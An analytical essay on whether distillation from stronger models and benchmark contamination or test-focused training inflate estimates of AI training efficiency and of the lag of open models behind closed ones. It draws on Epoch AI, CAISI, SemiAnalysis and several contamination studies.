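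Small students also make AI cheaper to run, which is separate from making it cheaper to train. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year. As leading models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach a quality that once required a large model. Byrnes did not test this explanation, but it fits the R1 students, since the 7B model needs about a fifth of R1's operations per token. Training costs may not have fallen at the same rate, because a developer can train a small model on so much text that it costs as much to train as a larger one. Byrnes's only estimate of how much better data reduces training costs is the rough guess of 8× in the nanochat comparison.

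### Distilled models in the trend

Leaving out the known distilled models doesn't slow the trend in Ho and colleagues' estimates, though it should if distillation accounted for much of the measured progress. The rate is about 6× a year without those models and 5× with them.

The difference between 5 and 6 means very little. Adding the distilled models brought in a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which lowered the average k from 0.168 to 0.1625. The yearly rise in b was then about 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.5. The same formula as before, exp(rise in b ÷ k), converts that interval to a range from no progress to about 22× a year.

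The comparison was also unlikely to reveal an effect even if there is one. It covers frontier models, while many of the known distilled models are smaller, less capable versions of them. The group classed as undistilled may also contain distilled models, because developers rarely disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled its leading model o3 from GPT-4.5. Lambert thinks Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Many recent models also trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data, and there is no obvious threshold for excluding them.

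The same doubt applies to Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic trained some of them on the outputs of a larger internal model, that figure leaves out part of the compute used to produce them.

Fitting a line through the cheapest models is even riskier, because distilled models are more likely to be among them. As with inflated scores, the slope is too steep when the line starts with an undistilled model and ends with a distilled one. In MIRI's data, the line for index scores of at least 35 falls at 26× a year from 20 January to 10 September 2025, or about eightfold in total. If distillation made the last model on the line five times cheaper to train and saved nothing on the first, the rest of the fall would be only 1.6-fold, or about 2× a year. The models on this line may not differ in that way, but a saving within Epoch AI's range could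 account for most of a steep slope over a short period.

Whether to exclude distilled models depends on how the trend will be used. Ho and colleagues left them out of the main estimate because they wanted to relate a frontier model's capability to the compute in its own final run, and a distilled model also benefits from compute spent on its teacher. Scher kept them in, listing distillation among the reasons why catch-up may outpace progress at the frontier. Including them suits forecasts of when others will match today's best model, since next year's followers will have teachers too. But this assumes that leaders keep offering their strongest models to the public. Epoch AI notes that leaders could restrict those models to internal use or selected customers, and followers would then lose much of the saving from distillation.

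### How much followers rely on distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic, as quoted by Lambert, counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought examples of coding, tool use and other agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek's requests included reasoning and grading answers.

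Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens of example answers. One pass over 400 billion tokens with a model of R1's size would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 3% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's final run, so even distillation on this scale adds little to a count of training compute.

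Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next large model. On the same assumption about length, however, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, compared with the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to train all the models it distilled from R1. That could be enough to affect a narrow skill, if the exchanges were suitable for training.

The practice extends well beyond these three companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them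 to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much it saves. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

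Lambert sides with the sceptics, mainly because of how reinforcement learning works. During that stage, a model attempts a problem, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, and a follower can't replace them with a rival's answers because they have to come from the model itself.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* adds that example answers from a stronger model now mainly give a follower a start in a new field, such as research-level physics. The follower must then spend a long time generating and filtering more data, and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Distillation's share of the final performance shrinks as this later work contributes more. The most capable model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo 3 and another open project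 struggled to get good results from the strongest models, and a smaller model often taught better. Busbridge and colleagues similarly found in experiments that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse.

Lambert does not measure how much distillation's contribution has shrunk, and DeepSeek's 32B experiment shows that in early 2025 distillation could still beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. But followers seem likely to pay for a growing share of their post-training themselves. If so, the bias could reverse. A trend line that starts with heavily distilled models and ends with models that rely less on a teacher would understate how fast training is becoming more efficient.

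## Inflated benchmark scores and the lag of open models behind closed ones

The claim that a follower has matched a leader for less compute depends on accurate benchmark scores as well as a correct count of the follower's compute. If the follower's scores are too high, a cheap later model looks equal to an expensive earlier one that is more capable.

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability for two reasons. The first is contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. The second is benchmark optimisation, where developers train a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests. This breaks no rule and teaches a real but narrow skill, so it raises scores more than general ability.

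### Leaked questions

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that training on leaked benchmark questions can raise a model's score with little data. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Alibaba model and tested them on six maths and science benchmarks. The first copy, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42%. The second, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks themselves, averaged 53%. The third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61%. The contaminated copy therefore closed more than half of the gap between the two clean copies with about 1% as much fine-tuning data as the third, and it beat the third on one maths benchmark.

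Some released models show clear signs of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same tests, including 96% of HumanEval (short programming problems) and 80% of GSM8K (school maths problems). It also reproduced a typo from one of the original programming problems.

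The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's lost 1.5 or less. This adjustment can understate a model's ability, since the model could have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE, for example, could surely solve more of HumanEval than the 4% that remains. But the method also misses some leaks, because it counts only near-verbatim copies.

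Contamination makes followers look too efficient only if it raises their scores more than the leaders' scores, and leading models have seen test questions too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks in that benchmark, which tests models on repairing real software.

A benchmark's questions spread across the web after publication, so later models are more likely to train on them, which may inflate their scores. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 33% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, in a training corpus that ends in 2022. That was about 17 times the share in a corpus that ends in 2020, although the later corpus is also larger. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that overlap doesn't affect every model's score equally. Counting leaked questions therefore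 can't show how much a score is inflated.

### Practising the test task

Benchmark optimisation may matter more. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, c is the point at which extra compute starts to help, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. On a chart of training compute, this advantage would look like better efficiency.

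Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage was not statistically significant. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave those models an advantage over the rest about as large as the newer models' original one.

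Memorised questions probably don't explain the result. Newer models had no apparent advantage on ARC-Challenge and another test, HellaSwag, in the usual format, but they appeared to have one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models seem to have been trained more on answering multiple-choice questions.

This practice can make a model look much more efficient while using very little compute compared with pre-training. After the adjustment, newer models only modestly improved the best score available for a given amount of pre-training compute. The study covers base models of up to 70 billion parameters, draws most of its evidence from two tests, and predates reasoning models. Equal fine-tuning may also hide a useful gain, because someone who wants help with maths benefits from a model that needs no further training.

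In May 2026, a new set of coding tasks called DeepSWE spread models' scores over 70 percentage points, compared with 30 on the older SWE-Bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, scored 24%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, fell from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. Harder tasks could also spread the scores out, so the wider range doesn't prove that the old scores were inflated.

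*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that by November a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 84% on 89 of the DeepSWE tasks. It scored 68% on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of those 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 76% to 63%. Each score fell by nearly a fifth after these slight changes, though some of the changes may simply have made the tasks harder.

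Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to have seen hidden parts of another test, Terminal-Bench. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the hidden grading checks that each voice stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, which the task doesn't mention. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. The researchers ran neither coding experiment on closed models, so the results don't show whether those models have the same problem to the same degree.

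### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Most estimates of how fast followers catch up compare open-weight models with closed ones, since the leading developers keep their best models closed. These estimates measure the lag, which is the time between when a leading model reaches a score and when a follower's model matches it.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. For its October 2025 estimate, it drew one line through the best closed models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) over time and another through the best open models' scores, then averaged the time gap between the lines at equal scores. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI reported as three months. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, which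 scored 125, therefore counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. At times there was no lag, as when Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag of open models for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open model on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the ECI. An open model counted as a match if it beat the leader in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 ECI points.

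This rule favors followers, and noisier scores make it easier for a model to count as a match. If the open model's central estimate must exceed the leader's, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. The leading score has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress at the frontier. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the two estimates use different methods and cover very different periods.

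Epoch AI separately reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag differs from the open–closed lag even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The open–closed comparison also includes Meta's open models, and the Chinese–American one uses a stricter rule that counts two models as matching only if their scores are within one ECI point.

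More recent estimates measure the lag in particular skills. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months in September. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

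One unusually strong release can greatly lengthen every follower's lag, even if none of them has become less efficient. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities.

### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

If followers' scores are more inflated than leaders' scores, open models should be further behind closed ones on questions developers can't see than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. On each benchmark it set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private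 ones.

The researchers suggest that developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more for the tests. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that these developers push harder for high scores on public benchmarks, and warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

But the two sets of benchmarks also test different skills. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private, while the public set includes older tests of knowledge and school maths. Some of the lag on private benchmarks may also be an artefact. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. Closed models receive the questions of another test, ARC-AGI, through their developers' servers. Either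 kind of access could inflate the leading closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag.

DeepSeek reported scores for its open model V4 Pro that were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 Pro and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test to rule out a faulty setup.

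| Benchmark | Skill tested | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
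| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition maths | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds. V4 Pro's position depends heavily on the scale's equal weighting of five fields. It beats Opus 4.6 in all three maths contests but is 17 points behind on the only abstract reasoning benchmark.

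The two software tests fit the idea that V4 Pro's public scores are inflated. It trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and 16 on the held-out one, although repairing software and rewriting it in another language are different tasks. The hacking test fits less well, because V4 Pro is also 14 points behind there, and CAISI built that test from challenges on a university's platform and doesn't class it as held out. V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions. Contamination and benchmark optimisation probably explain part of the longer lag on private tests, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. Testing this would require running both open and closed models on public tasks and fresh versions of the same tasks.

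CAISI's newer assessment gives a shorter lag. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

### A lag that shrinks and grows

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that a single trend hides a cycle in which a leader finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then followers work out what it did and catch up, partly through distillation. The article divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, with different benchmarks for each.

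In the reasoning era, an open model matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. In the agentic era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2.

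The article measures how long followers took to match the first leading model of an era, and by then the leaders had moved on. So it doesn't necessarily contradict the LessWrong study, which found that the lag behind the frontier was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues also give a reason to doubt their own scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

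### From months of lag to training compute

The difference between the public and private results gives a rough idea of how much inflated scores could distort efficiency estimates. Suppose public benchmarks understate the lag by four months, entirely because of score inflation. Leading models gain about 0.55 capability units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 0.18 in four months. With k = 0.168, the formula exp(d/k) gives exp(0.18/0.168), or about 3, so the follower would look about three times as efficient as it is.

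The answer ranges from 2.5 to 4.6 across the values of k for the individual Llama families. If inflation explains only two of the four months, it falls to 1.7. All these figures describe an error in a follower's level of efficiency at one time, not in the yearly fall in compute.

The lag between two models can't replace a measurement of training cost, because it doesn't measure how much compute either model used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has an ECI score of 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok 4 and GPT-5, two leading models released about six months earlier, scored 147 and 150. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and that GPT-5 took 11 times as much. The lag is nearly the same in both comparisons, but the apparent saving in compute differs almost eightfold.

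Lag also depends on when developers release their models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so a follower that releases its models sooner after training looks closer than it is. The same gap in capability is also a shorter lag when the leaders improve faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year, so a follower 7 points behind was 14 months behind. At the current 14 points a year, it would be six months behind.

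The fall in training costs may be real even if benchmark scores are inflated. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones do, but calls it naive to credit their progress only to overfitting. Open models are far behind on a few unusual tests and unexpectedly strong on many others. The MaxxBench results also suggest real ability, since both models kept more than four fifths of their scores on the changed tasks.

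Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this view, because equal practice removed nearly all of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8K. But recent followers' savings look too large for a threefold error to erase. If Kimi K2.5's elevenfold saving over GPT-5 were overstated threefold, the true saving would still be almost fourfold, in less than six months.
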